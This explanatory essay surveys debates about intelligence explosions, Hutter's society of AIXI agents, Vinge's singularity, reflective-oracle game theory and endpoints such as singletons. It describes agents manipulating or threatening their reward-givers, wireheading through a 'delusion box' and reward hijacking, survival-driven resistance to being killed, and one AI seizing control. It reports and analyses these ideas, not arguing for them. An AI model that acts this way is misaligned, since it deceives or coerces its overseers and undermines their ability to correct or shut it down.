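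He adds that too much information can amount to none. A library of every possible book has no information content, because picking out a particular book takes as many letters as writing it.

These arguments don't show that outsiders would miss the explosion. Computers today compress or encrypt most of what they send, so someone who taps an internet cable also sees something close to noise, but that person can still see the parcels people order online being delivered. Noise is also a poor sign of intelligence, since a compressed folder of holiday photos looks much the same as a compressed folder of new physics. The library resembles a society that writes every possible book, whereas intelligent minds would presumably choose which ones to write.

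### The view from inside

If the insiders' computers never got faster or more numerous, Hutter would expect new inventions and fashions, and perhaps sudden collapses. He finds an intelligence explosion implausible in that case, even with better algorithms, but doesn't argue for this in detail. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe a feedback loop in AI software that would be a counterexample if it went far enough.

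If computing power does grow, the effect depends on how the insiders use it. If they sped up their minds and surroundings equally, nobody would become more intelligent, and nobody could tell the difference from within, because clocks would speed up along with thoughts. Insiders who could observe the outside world would see it slow down. After ten doublings in speed, one day outside would last almost three years for them. Hutter notes that the people outside would seem slower but not less intelligent.

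In the speed explosion, infinitely many of the insiders' two-year periods fit into four calendar years. The insiders therefore have an endless future, during which the outside world seems to come to a halt. Hutter compares this with falling into a black hole, where the roles are reversed. An astronaut who falls in reaches the singularity at the centre after a finite time on her own watch, while a distant observer sees her slow down and never quite cross the event horizon. In the speed explosion, the distant observer reaches the singularity after four years, while the insiders never reach it.

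If only the agent speeds up, its surroundings seem slow to it, so it has more time to think between observations and should make better decisions. But thinking can't replace missing information. If a coin lands heads six times in ten tosses, no amount of thought will reveal whether it is biased, because a fair coin gives six or more heads about 38% of the time.

Speeding up only the environment lets the agent see more coin tosses before each decision. After 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, it can be almost certain that the coin is biased. For the agent, a faster environment is the same as slowing down in an unchanged one. Its decisions are better informed, but it has less time to think about each piece of information, and its fixed computing power limits how much it can process. Hutter allows that these better decisions might count as a rise in intelligence. The agent could notice if only it or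 only its environment sped up, because its surroundings would seem to slow down in the first case and speed up in the second.

Finally, the extra computing power could go into adding individuals who think at the same speed as before. Each would have a fixed amount of computing power, so Hutter expects individual intelligence to stay bounded. The society might become more intelligent, much as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but it isn't obvious that this could continue without limit. Hutter sees no clear link between the number of people making a decision and how intelligent it is. If the society's intelligence did explode, its members would not experience this as individuals.

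### Could everyone miss it?

Hutter calls these cases caricatures and expects a real society to mix fast and slow minds of many kinds, but he still concludes that an intelligence explosion might be unobservable. For insiders, his cases give this conclusion little support. When everything speeds up equally, insiders notice nothing because their intelligence hasn't changed, so there is no intelligence explosion. When an agent's decisions improve, it can compare itself with its slower or faster surroundings. The growing society is the only case where an explosion could happen without its members feeling it, and they could learn about it from old records, just as we know that people in 1800 had no aeroplanes.

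In his reply to the symposium on his article, Chalmers was somewhat more inclined to think that an explosion would be visible from both inside and outside. He expected the insiders' world to contain some processes that hadn't sped up. For example, a signal traveling at the speed of light would still take about a fifteenth of a second to reach the other side of the Earth, which would feel like more than 18 hours to a mind running a million times as fast as ours. Insiders spread across the planet would notice the growing delays, unless their whole world ran slowly enough to hide the delays.

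Chalmers also expected better algorithms to cause differences in quality that would show up even during a speed explosion. Software minds could test for this by keeping copies of their earlier versions. If a mind can solve problems that its old copy can't with the same memory and number of operations, the improvement isn't just speed.

Outsiders can judge results without following the thinking behind them. Finding the two prime factors of a number with many hundreds of digits is extremely hard, but anyone with a computer can check the answer by multiplying them. People could also test a new medicine without knowing how a machine thought of it. From such results, outsiders could tell that the insiders had become more capable, but not whether they were more intelligent or merely faster.

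This distinction may not always matter. Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses in the Manhattan Project achieved in five years, and considers it at least as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs. He suggests separating gains in speed from gains in algorithms, then stipulating which count as gains in intelligence.

According to Hutter, outsiders could understand what they saw if people were already close to the upper limit of intelligence, which he thinks unlikely. They could follow a slow-motion recording for as long as their equipment kept up, and they would see that there had been a speed explosion without much of an intelligence explosion.

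His doubts about outsiders are more convincing for the later stages. An inward-looking society might stop sharing its results, leaving outsiders little to study except its heat and electricity use. Vinge similarly suggested that people might mistake a superhuman intelligence for another force of nature. Chalmers agrees that outsiders are unlikely to observe the entire process, though he expects even an inward explosion to have external effects. Outsiders could therefore know that an explosion had begun without knowing how far it had gone.

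### Can we predict what smarter minds will do?

People who saw an explosion coming might still be unable to say what would follow it, which is why Vinge chose the word "singularity". In his 1993 essay, he wrote that animals often adapt no faster than natural selection, which has to test every change in the real world. People can test ideas in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought that minds able to run such simulations much faster still would be as different from us as we are from the lower animals. He wrote that science fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set their most extreme ideas millions of years ahead, but now their extrapolations led to something unknowable quite soon.

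The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, invited 34 people to comment on the idea. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied. He found that their most frequent objection was to his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable, whereas people had usually objected to his claim that machines could equal human minds.

Hanson himself objected, in Vinge's summary, that any creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way, though perhaps slowly. Vinge had compared people facing superhumans to goldfish facing people. But goldfish seem unable to think abstractly at all, while people can reason about minds very different from their own. Vinge admitted he had no decisive answer. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he increasingly found a more modest picture plausible. In that picture, the self-aware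 part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person, but would have extraordinarily good intuition because of the vast unconscious processing beneath it.

In the open email discussion that followed (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), Hal Finney pointed out that even insects predict people fairly well at the level that matters to them. Butterflies avoid large animals, including us, and lice thrive on us without understanding anything about our lives. He argued that we might likewise predict some simple things about superhuman minds. His example also shows the danger of relying on such predictions, because insects can't foresee insecticide.

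The disagreement is partly about what we are trying to predict. A beginner can't predict the moves of a strong chess program but can confidently predict that it will win. We can also rule some things out. Vinge accepted that Michael Nielsen, another commentator, had given good examples of clear goals that even superhuman minds couldn't reach. For instance, if nothing can travel faster than light, a superhuman mind can't either.

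The strong claim is therefore wrong if it means that we can know nothing about a world with superhuman minds. It is also hard to hold consistently, because someone who knew nothing about that world couldn't say that progress there would be fast. These objections don't apply to Vinge's milder claim that progress in such a world would be qualitatively harder to understand than past progress. In slides for a talk, Vinge (2005) again described what lies beyond the singularity as less knowable, rather than unknowable.

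Hanson objected to the milder version, complaining to Finney and colleagues that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon superhumans would come and how fast things would then change, but these weren't part of his concept.

### An event or a moving horizon?

Michael Lorrey, who also took part in the email discussion, thought people would never reach the singularity because it would recede like the horizon as they approached. Their own intelligence would grow along the way, so they would be able to see further ahead. They would always think of themselves as human and of the superhuman as something still to come.

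Vinge agreed that a person who became superhuman would see an intelligence explosion more as a horizon, but he preferred "singularity" for two main reasons. First, the human mind had been flexible enough to cope with earlier technological horizons, but he expected this change to be about as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. Second, he thought "horizon" suggests that the same person is there before and after the change. He didn't think it natural to describe an embryo becoming a child as the embryo moving towards a horizon.

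In a speed explosion, the same limit on foresight can stay near a fixed date for outsiders while moving steadily forward for insiders. Suppose everyone can foresee the next ten doublings of computing speed but nothing after them. At the start, they can see all but the last day and a half of the four years. After five doublings, they can see all but the last hour or so. An outsider's view therefore always ends just before month 48. Insiders can always see twenty years ahead, because ten doublings always take twenty years of their own time.

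The fixed date disappears if no doubling can take less than a month. Once the doublings reach that minimum, ten of them always take ten months, so outsiders can always predict ten months ahead. The limit on prediction then moves forward for them too, so they never reach it.

The creation of the first superhuman mind would still be an event, but people might not agree on when it happened. In a "hard takeoff", as Vinge defines it, the transition might take less than 100 hours and come without obvious warning. In a "soft takeoff", it takes years, and people may disagree even about when it began and ended.

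Some people think the singularity has already happened. Damien Sullivan argued in the email discussion that firms, markets and laws combine people into superhuman intelligences, which can build things no single person fully understands, such as a Boeing 747. He also imagined people dissolving into "an inhuman soup of thinking abilities" while an economist saw only a modest rise in national output. Vinge recalled an audience member at a 1982 AI conference saying that this collective kind of singularity had happened centuries ago.

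## What would a society of maximally intelligent agents be like?

Hutter argues that competition among software minds would push them to approximate AIXI as closely as their computers allow. AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score on the universal intelligence measure. Agents that approximate it would probably seek resources, improve themselves and manipulate whoever controls their rewards. Researchers have since proved that agents much like AIXI can learn to predict one another and settle into stable behaviour, though only under strong assumptions. It is less clear that competition would produce such agents.

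### Two arguments for a society of AIXIs

Laid out in steps, Hutter's main argument runs as follows.

1. A virtual world contains many agents that act freely, sometimes cooperating and sometimes competing.
2. The agents use up whatever computing power there is, so it is always scarce.
3. Agents that aim to acquire computing power get more of it than agents with other goals, so they spread while the others die out.
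4. Intelligence helps agents compete, and the computing power available to each agent keeps growing, so the surviving agents become more and more intelligent.
5. AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible.
6. The society therefore converges on AIXI, as far as its computing power allows.

No agent can become AIXI, so Hutter means that the agents would all aim to act as AIXI does and would fall short only because they lacked computing power.

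Hutter doesn't expect a society of maximally intelligent agents to be either heaven or hell. Agents would fight over resources, which the winners would enjoy and the losers would hate. They would limit their hostility only when that served their own interests. Countries have mostly replaced war with economic competition for a similar reason, since modern weapons make most wars a loss for both sides. The argument doesn't cover a world with a single mind, or a society so tightly controlled that it works like an anthill. He thinks intelligence would need a quite different definition in those cases.

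Hutter also argues more briefly that if an intelligence singularity happens and AIXI is the most intelligent agent, then the agents at that point must be AIXIs. This assumes most of what it is supposed to show, and Hutter thinks physics will probably prevent intelligence from becoming infinite. The argument also doesn't explain why there would be many agents instead of one.

Hutter writes only that the endpoint "could be" a society of maximally intelligent individuals, "whether it deserves the name singularity or not". The idea appeals to him partly because AIXI has an exact definition, so mathematicians can study how a society of AIXIs would behave without building one.

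### How would the agents behave?

Hutter lists questions that such a study might settle, with tentative answers to some of them.

| Question | Hutter's answer | His reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Would AIXI listen to a teacher and trust them? | Likely yes | None given |
| Would it tamper with its own reward, as a drug user does? | Likely no | It would die, so its long-term reward would be small |
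| Would it copy itself? | Likely yes | If it believes that copies would serve its goals |
| Would it commit suicide? | Depends on its upbringing | Yes if it expects maximal reward forever afterwards, no if it expects minimal reward |
| Would agents that fall short of AIXI improve themselves? | Likely yes | Improvement increases reward |
| Would AIXI manipulate or threaten teachers to get more reward? | Likely yes | None given |

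He leaves open whether AIXIs would be lazy, whether they would need extra rewards for curiosity, and whether they would be friendly or psychopathic.

The two answers about teachers are compatible because AIXI is designed only to maximize reward. It would follow a teacher's advice or threaten the teacher, depending on which it expected to bring more reward.

The answer about suicide depends heavily on what an agent believes. *Simpleton Gambit*, from the online forum LessWrong, describes a similar case in which an agent can get an extremely high reward if it makes itself unable to do anything afterwards. An agent that maximises its utility accepts, but if it was wrong about the offer, it ends up with very little and can't correct the mistake.

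Hutter's answer about tampering is the most doubtful. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) gave agents that closely resemble AIXI a "delusion box", which lets them change their own inputs. They argue that three kinds of agent would use it. A reward-seeking agent can give itself the maximum reward of 1 at every step, which is more than it would average outside the box. A goal-seeking agent can make itself observe that it has reached its goal, and a prediction-seeking agent can feed itself predictable observations. Only a knowledge-seeking agent, which looks for environments it knows nothing about, would not use the box consistently.

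In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Bill Hibbard points out that their arguments are not complete proofs. He also doesn't see knowledge-seeking as a general remedy, because people will want to build agents for many other purposes.

Hutter expects AIXI to refuse because tampering would kill it, but tampering needn't be fatal. Suppose an agent can get a reward of 0.8 a day from honest work for 1,000 days, or 800 in total. If the box gave 1 a day but killed the agent after 100 days, the agent would get only 100 and should refuse. If it could spend 100 days making the box safe and the other 900 inside, it would get 900. Ring and Orseau also considered agents whose code the environment can rewrite, which makes them mortal. They found that under reasonable circumstances, the reward-seeking agent behaves as if its only task were to survive.

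Hutter later accepted much of this. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020), he and his co-authors write that AIXI eventually degenerates into "reward hijacking", so nobody can get it to solve arbitrary tasks.

The universal intelligence measure doesn't penalise an agent for tampering with its reward. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes an inner reward from the reward that an agent observes. A delusion can make the agent observe the same reward, such as the maximum, whatever the inner reward is. The measure counts the reward an agent receives, so an agent that deludes itself this way gets a high score. Hibbard proposes defining an agent's utility by its model of the world instead of by its observations. Such an agent might avoid deluding itself, but it would score lower than AIXI wherever tampering increases the reward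 received.

An agent that can improve its own skills may also be able to rewrite its goals. An agent that wants to cure a disease could change its goal to something it has already achieved. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt and three colleagues (2016) conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences and judges the future by its current goals. Such an agent would reject the change because its successor would leave the disease uncured, whereas an agent that judged the future by its new goal would accept the change.

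### Why AIXI can't model another AIXI

AIXI considers only computable environments. AIXI itself is uncomputable, so an environment that contains a second AIXI isn't among its hypotheses. It assigns that environment a probability of zero, even when it is the true one, and no amount of evidence can raise that. This is a serious problem for Hutter's endpoint, because the claim that AIXI is the best agent assumes a computable environment, and in a society of AIXIs every agent's environment is uncomputable.

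Limiting every agent's computing power doesn't remove the difficulty. An agent that considers every program with up to a million steps per move needs far more than a million steps per move itself, so the programs it considers don't include agents that compute as much as it does.

The game of matching pennies shows that two agents cannot always predict each other. Each player shows heads or tails. The matcher wins if the coins are the same, and the mismatcher wins if they differ. If each player tries to predict the other by simulation, the matcher simulates the mismatcher, who simulates the matcher, and so on without end. No other method could let both succeed either, because if both correctly predicted a definite choice, both would win the same round, which is impossible.

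In game theory, the solution is for both players to choose at random, with equal chances. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. But AIXI has no reason to choose at random. Suppose the matcher is an AIXI and concludes that its opponent behaves like a fair coin, which is a computable hypothesis. Heads and tails are then equally good, so the matcher follows a fixed rule for ties, such as "show heads". A mismatcher that is also an AIXI soon notices all the heads and shows tails every time. The matcher notices this and switches to tails, the mismatcher responds in turn, and nothing guarantees that this process ever ends.

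The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players in an endlessly repeated game come close to a Nash equilibrium if they respond optimally to their beliefs and those beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give a positive probability to what the others will actually do. The grain of truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that meets this condition. The set must include a player's best responses when the player is uncertain which strategies in the set the others are using.

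Small sets of strategies that meet this condition are easy to find. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. One such set contains the strategies that cooperate until a certain round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. A player who isn't sure when the other will defect should cooperate until shortly before defection seems likely, and that strategy is in the set. But adding "tit for tat", which copies the other player's last move, breaks the condition because the best response is then no longer in the set. Researchers took 22 years to find the first large set that meets the condition.

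### Reflective oracles

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) solves the problem with a reflective oracle, which Fallenstein and others had introduced a year earlier. A program can query the oracle about whether some program outputs 1 with a probability above a given number, even if that program also consults the oracle. The oracle must answer correctly unless the probability exactly equals the number, in which case it may answer at random. If the program in question might never finish, the oracle can also divide the probability of its not finishing among the possible outputs.

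The random answers avoid a version of the liar paradox. A program could ask the oracle whether its own output will be 1 with a probability above one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. The oracle would be wrong if it always gave the same answer. But if it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, and in that case the oracle may answer at random.

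Leike and colleagues gave every agent and environment access to the same oracle. To choose between heads and tails, an agent considers a program that outputs 1 with a probability of

½ + (value of heads − value of tails) / 2

and asks the oracle whether this is above one half. If heads is better, the answer must be yes, and if tails is better, it must be no. The agent is therefore itself just a program that consults the oracle, and environments that contain it are among the hypotheses of every other agent. All of them have a grain of truth.

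In matching pennies, suppose both players know each other's programs. If the matcher showed heads more than half the time, tails would be strictly better for the mismatcher, so the oracle would have to recommend tails to it every time. Tails would then be better for the matcher too, so it wouldn't be showing heads. The same reasoning rules out every combination except the one in which both players show heads exactly half the time. Neither player has to decide to randomise, because the oracle answers randomly when the options are tied.

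No computer can run a reflective oracle, but some are "limit-computable", which means a program can produce better and better guesses at the oracle's answers, although nobody can tell when a guess is close enough. The program starts with rough answers to a few questions and checks that they are consistent. It then adds questions and precision, and backtracks whenever it can't extend its answers consistently.

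### What would they settle on?

Whether such agents reach an equilibrium depends on what they know and how they choose.

| What the agents know | How they choose | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| The game and each other's strategies | Highest expected reward | A Nash equilibrium exists, and they can play it from the start |
| Only the game, which repeats endlessly | Highest expected reward | They come close to a Nash equilibrium |
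| Neither the game nor the strategies | Highest expected reward | They may never come close to one |
| Neither the game nor the strategies | Thompson sampling | They come close to a Nash equilibrium |

The result in the second row took longer to establish than the others. Leike and colleagues thought it followed immediately from Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, admit that the 2016 version didn't state or prove this result quite correctly, and they supply a proof.

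In the third row, bad starting beliefs can keep agents from learning. The 2016 example uses two agents who don't know that they are playing matching pennies, or even that they have an opponent. The matcher repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the mismatcher always shows heads. The matcher wins two-thirds of the rounds, though the mismatcher could win every round by showing tails, tails, heads. Neither agent ever departs from its habit, because each is almost certain that it would then lose all future reward. This is much like the AIXI with a built-in threat that Leike and Hutter constructed.

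Thompson sampling, in the fourth row, fixes this by making agents explore. Each agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by probability, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. Over time, it becomes almost certain that each agent could gain only a tiny amount by changing its strategy. However, an exploring agent sometimes passes up the action with the highest expected reward, so it scores lower than an agent that never does. The proof of convergence in an unknown world therefore doesn't cover the maximally intelligent agents of Hutter's argument.

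An equilibrium also needn't be good for anyone. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* warns that two Thompson-sampling agents might not learn to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, because defecting forever is an equilibrium too. The outcome depends on their starting beliefs and on chance.

The most artificial assumption is that everyone uses the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify, though they speculate that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind. The results also need exact ties between the values of different actions. Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed in 2001 that if small random amounts are added to the payoffs in games like matching pennies, ties almost never occur, so rational players don't randomise and don't converge. Wyeth and colleagues avoid this problem because their theory doesn't allow arbitrary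 changes to the payoffs, and the oracle can adjust the agents' estimates until two actions have exactly equal value.

AIXI also treats itself as separate from the world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), which Hutter co-wrote, describes agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Such an agent's actions can then serve as evidence about what similar agents will do.

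This could matter a great deal in a society of near-identical agents. Suppose two copies of the same agent play one round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. In classical game theory, the rational choice is to defect, because one player's choice can't affect the other's. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence expects its copy to choose the same, so it cooperates to get 3 rather than 1.

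Meulemans and colleagues show that a preference for simple hypotheses leads agents to expect such similarities. Describing two unrelated agents might take 1,000 bits each, but describing an agent and its copy takes only slightly more than 1,000 bits in total. The agents therefore start by assigning a far higher probability to the world with the copy. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the agents converge to an equilibrium in which each does the best it can according to its own beliefs about these similarities, though those beliefs could be wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to treat one's own choice as evidence of what similar agents will choose. If Hutter's agents did so, they might fight over resources much less than he expected.

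### Would competition really produce AIXIs?

Competition favors agents that spread, and these needn't be intelligent. Hutter concedes that bacteria survive and multiply very successfully without much intelligence. He also cites research suggesting that more intelligent people tend to have more power or economic success but fewer children. Software is easy to copy, so simple programs could have a large advantage in his virtual world. Suppose simple programs double the computing power they use every day, while cleverer programs, which need much more of it per copy, increase theirs by half. If both start with equal amounts, the simple programs will have about 315 times as much after 20 days. To avoid being crowded out, the clever programs would have to find a way to hold the simple ones back.

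Even if competition did reward intelligence, it wouldn't necessarily reward a high score on the universal intelligence measure. The score is an average over all computable environments, whereas the agents compete in only one. When computing power is limited, a program that uses all of it for one task can beat a more general program at that task, as Deep Blue would at chess. The best program for split-second trading is also unlikely to be the best for slow research. Orseau and Ring (2012) proposed a measure of "space-time embedded intelligence" for agents that the environment computes and can modify, and that must work within its limits of time and memory. There is no reason to expect one agent to score highest on such a measure in every environment, so a society could contain many different agents, each the best in its own niche.

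Equally intelligent agents can also want different things. AIXI pursues whatever earns it reward, and Hutter asks who would provide the rewards but doesn't settle on an answer. He expects competition to leave mainly agents whose goal is to acquire resources. But the survivors could have many different goals, because computing power is useful for almost any long-term goal. An agent that wants to prove theorems could spend a thousand years collecting computers first, and during that time it would compete as well as an agent that wants computers for their own sake. The survivors would also own different amounts of computing power.

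Finally, competition may leave only one winner. If all agents grow exponentially at the same rate, a 10% lead stays at 10%. If growth is faster than exponential, the lead widens. Suppose capability grows in proportion to its own square, with one agent starting at 1 and another at 1.1. By the time the first reaches 10, the second has reached 110. The second could then stop the first from growing. Once it had no rivals, competition would no longer push it towards AIXI, so it might stop well short of that.

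### Diversity and the value of a copied life

Hutter expects two changes long before any singularity. First, life would become more diverse. Unless laws or technical protections prevented it, people could copy and modify software minds as easily as they copy files today, and could run them at different speeds. He quotes the philosopher Andy Clark, who predicted "a new Cambrian explosion of body and mind". Hutter also expects designers to create intelligences for particular economic niches.

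This fits poorly with his prediction that everyone will converge on AIXI. Agents might diversify first and converge later, but the niches would have to disappear in between, and he doesn't explain why they would.

Second, an individual life would lose value. Hutter thinks we value life because it is expensive to replace and because evolution selects organisms that value their own lives. When something becomes cheap to replace, people value it less, as happened with physical labour after machines arrived. He expects governments to stop paying his salary once a digital version of him can do the same research almost for free. Someone with a backup from yesterday could take part in a dangerous activity for fun, since the worst outcome would be losing a day. Hutter therefore suggests it may be ethically acceptable to freeze, duplicate, modify or even kill software minds, as long as they are abundant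 or have backups.

However, the salary example is about the price of someone's work. A government that no longer needed Hutter's research would have a reason to stop paying him, but not a right to kill him. Population growth hasn't made human lives seem disposable either. The world's population has grown about fivefold since 1900, and many countries have abolished the death penalty in that time.

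The backup argument is stronger, but it depends on how old the backup is and whether a copy is the same person. Restoring a mind from a ten-year-old backup loses ten years of memories and relationships. Hutter believes identity survives copying, so for him a restored backup is the same person, but someone who thinks a copy is a new person would say the original has died.

A backup also doesn't undo suffering. Hutter believes that any sufficiently intelligent software is conscious, so experiments on these minds could hurt them. Because software is easy to copy, someone could hurt a million of them with little more than the computing power needed to run them.

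Hutter's own account of evolution gives another reason for doubt. If competition selects agents that value their survival, the survivors will resist being killed. Hutter expects agents to limit hostility when doing so serves their interests, and agents of similar strength could all benefit from a law against killing. An agent that cared only about its line of copies might accept the loss of one copy, but it would have as much reason to outlaw the destruction of all its backups as people have to outlaw murder.

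## What other endpoints are possible?

Hutter's society of AIXIs depends on competition that never ends and never produces a winner. Some writers instead expect a single agent to take control, and others expect societies to become more intelligent while their members stay limited. Other endpoints depend mainly on physics, and an explosion could also stall at a modest level. Some of these outcomes could occur together. For example, a world with one ruler could also have the best possible technology.

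### One agent in charge

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, uses "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and to control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory. A superintelligent machine that nobody could challenge would qualify, as would a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship. A government of the whole Earth wouldn't qualify if independent space colonies were within reach.

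A singleton could contain huge numbers of agents who pursue their own goals, as the citizens of a democracy do, and it might interfere so little that they hardly notice it. Bostrom even calls a world a singleton if everyone in it has come to hold the same values. Hutter's society doesn't fit that description, because each of his agents wants computing power for itself, which gives them similar goals but not a shared one.

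Bostrom thinks it "more likely true than not" that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. Political groups have grown from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international institutions, and if the trend continues, it ends with everyone under one order. People might also choose a singleton to solve problems that independent powers can't, such as arms races. The League of Nations and the United Nations both followed world wars, so another catastrophe could build support for one.

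A breakthrough in AI could also give one group enough of a lead to stop the others from catching up. Ord warns that self-improvement makes this more likely, because it widens the gap between the leading system and a rival a few months behind. A rival three months behind has 84% of the leader's capability if capability doubles every year, but only 12.5% if it doubles every month.

These arguments are about how a singleton might form, but an endpoint also has to last. Bostrom says only that a singleton might be permanently stable, if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent every internal challenge. For it to last forever, its risk of losing control would have to keep shrinking towards zero. At a constant risk of 1% per century, it would have about an even chance of lasting 6,900 years.

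Distance makes control harder. A message takes more than four years to reach the nearest star, and a mind running a million times as fast as ours would experience that delay as more than four million years. A singleton that spread to other stars would have to rely on its distant parts to keep the same goals without supervision.

A singleton could also stagnate. Bostrom points out that when one state adopts a ruinous economic system, other states may overtake it, take in its emigrants or serve as a model for reform. A singleton has no neighbours to do any of this, so it might stop far short of the best possible technology and stay there.

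Hutter calls a world "monistic" if it contains a single mind or a tightly controlled society. He suggests that lasting global cooperation might require a powerful world government that could quickly remove anyone who broke the rules, which would greatly reduce privacy and freedom. Such a world might be more peaceful than one shaped by evolution.

Hutter thinks intelligence would need a different definition in a monistic world, but he doesn't supply one or explain why the old one fails. He may think so because he treats the ability to survive and replicate as a key trait of intelligence in competitive worlds, and that ability means little when there is nobody to compete with. But the universal intelligence measure doesn't require rivals, so a lone agent would still have a score, even without competition to raise it.

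### A society that thinks as a unit

In collective intelligence, a society becomes more intelligent, though each of its members may stay quite limited. In *The Global Superorganism*, Heylighen (2007) models human society as a living system made up of living systems, like an ant colony. On his account, something is alive because it produces its own components, as a cell does. People and their machines likewise produce more people and machines. No single country does this entirely alone, because each imports some of its parts and knowledge, but global society does. Heylighen expects its computer networks to develop into a "global brain" that can learn, make decisions and act on them.

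His companion paper, *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, explains what would drive this. When someone changes a shared environment, the change can prompt others to continue the work. Wikipedia grows this way, as strangers correct and extend each other's articles without a manager or an overall plan. Better shared tools speed up invention, and some inventions improve the tools. Heylighen thinks this acceleration will lead to a "metasystem transition", in which separate units combine into a higher-level one, as single cells once formed multicellular organisms. He expects the process to bring more freedom and diversity, not totalitarian control.

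The comparison with cells is doubtful. Nearly all the cells in an animal's body carry the same genes, so they gain little by competing. People do compete, and Heylighen concedes that they are "genetically ambivalent towards social systems". He compares human society to a sponge or a slime mould, whose cells can also survive alone. *References on the Global Brain / Superorganism*, a reading list, describes a 1995 paper that found serious obstacles to further integration. Software minds with shared goals might integrate more easily than people. Even then, a metasystem transition only moves growth to a higher level, so Heylighen would need another argument to show where growth stops.

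Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, make a similar case for AI. They argue that every earlier intelligence explosion created a new social unit instead of a better brain, so the usual picture of a single mind improving itself to godlike intelligence is almost certainly wrong. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew. Language let people pass on knowledge without each generation having to rediscover it. Writing, law and bureaucracy coordinated people over longer periods than any of them could plan for. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand their role in the whole economy, but the system still worked. Evans and colleagues expect the next explosion to grow out of billions of people interacting with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of AI agents.

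They also cite experiments on reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Models such as DeepSeek-R1 produce something like a debate, in which different perspectives question and correct each other. The researchers amplified these conversations and found that the debate contributed to the models' greater accuracy on hard problems. Models also became more conversational when developers rewarded them only for correct answers.

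These experiments support the value of debate, but the debates took place inside single models. A dominant machine could think the same way, so the results don't count against a singleton. The historical argument isn't decisive either. Our ancestors couldn't redesign their own brains, so cooperation was the quickest way for them to achieve more. Engineers can enlarge or improve a machine as well as connect it to others, and Evans and colleagues don't show that connecting machines will always work better.

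Adding members also helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose 101 agents vote on yes-or-no questions, and each is right 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If they are copies that all make the same mistakes, the majority is still right only 60% of the time. On harder questions, where each agent is right 40% of the time, a majority vote among independent agents is less accurate than a single agent, and is right only about 2% of the time.

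Evans and colleagues put much of their hope in institutions. A courtroom works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined roles that different people can fill, and they want similar roles for AI agents, including some that check other AI systems. Such a society would still contain conflict, but rules would govern it. In Hutter's society, by contrast, agents restrain themselves only when it serves their own interests.

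It isn't clear what the maximum would be for such a society. Evans and colleagues deny that intelligence is a single quantity, and *A World of Views* (Veitas and Weinbaum, 2014) calls even the attempt to quantify it highly misleading. If this is right, a society could keep gaining new abilities without getting closer to a maximum.

### Technology near its limit

Technological maturity is a state in which a civilisation can do almost everything that physics and its resources allow. Further research would bring few gains, but the civilisation could still spread through space. Sandberg describes a possible route to this state in which there are only finitely many useful facts about nature, new ones become harder to find as more are known, and knowledge therefore follows a logistic curve. The steep part of the curve would be a "historically very brief" transition to "a maximally advanced state".

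Suppose a civilisation starts with 1% of all useful knowledge, and its knowledge doubles about every ten years at first. It would reach 99% after about 130 years. Our galaxy is roughly 100,000 light years across, so crossing it would take at least 100,000 years. Almost all of the civilisation's history would come after its period of rapid discovery. By then, each kilogram of its computers might already be as capable as possible, but its total resources could keep growing, no faster than the cube of time.

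This spread through space would probably end too, because the accelerating expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach. In the standard model of cosmology, a ship that left today at nearly the speed of light could never reach a galaxy that is now more than about 17 billion light years away. Most galaxies in the observable universe are farther away than that.

Technological maturity could involve one agent or many. Bostrom cites a model by Robin Hanson in which independent colonisers race each other into space and use up the resources they find. A singleton could prevent this race, but equally advanced rivals might not be able to stop racing.

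The scenario depends on useful knowledge running out, which Sandberg presents only as a possibility. Even if the laws of physics are simple enough to learn completely, there may be no limit to the useful things we could build using them. For example, there are about 10^301 different strings of 1,000 bits, so no civilisation could test every program of that length. Sandberg adds that culture and other kinds of value might keep growing after knowledge levels off.

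### Turning inward

In *The Transcension Hypothesis*, Smart (2011) argues that advanced civilisations move into smaller, denser and more efficient computers until they end up in something like a black hole, rather than spreading across the galaxy. Hutter's inward explosion stops at the most computation possible per unit of matter, whereas Smart's continues until the civilisation disappears from view.

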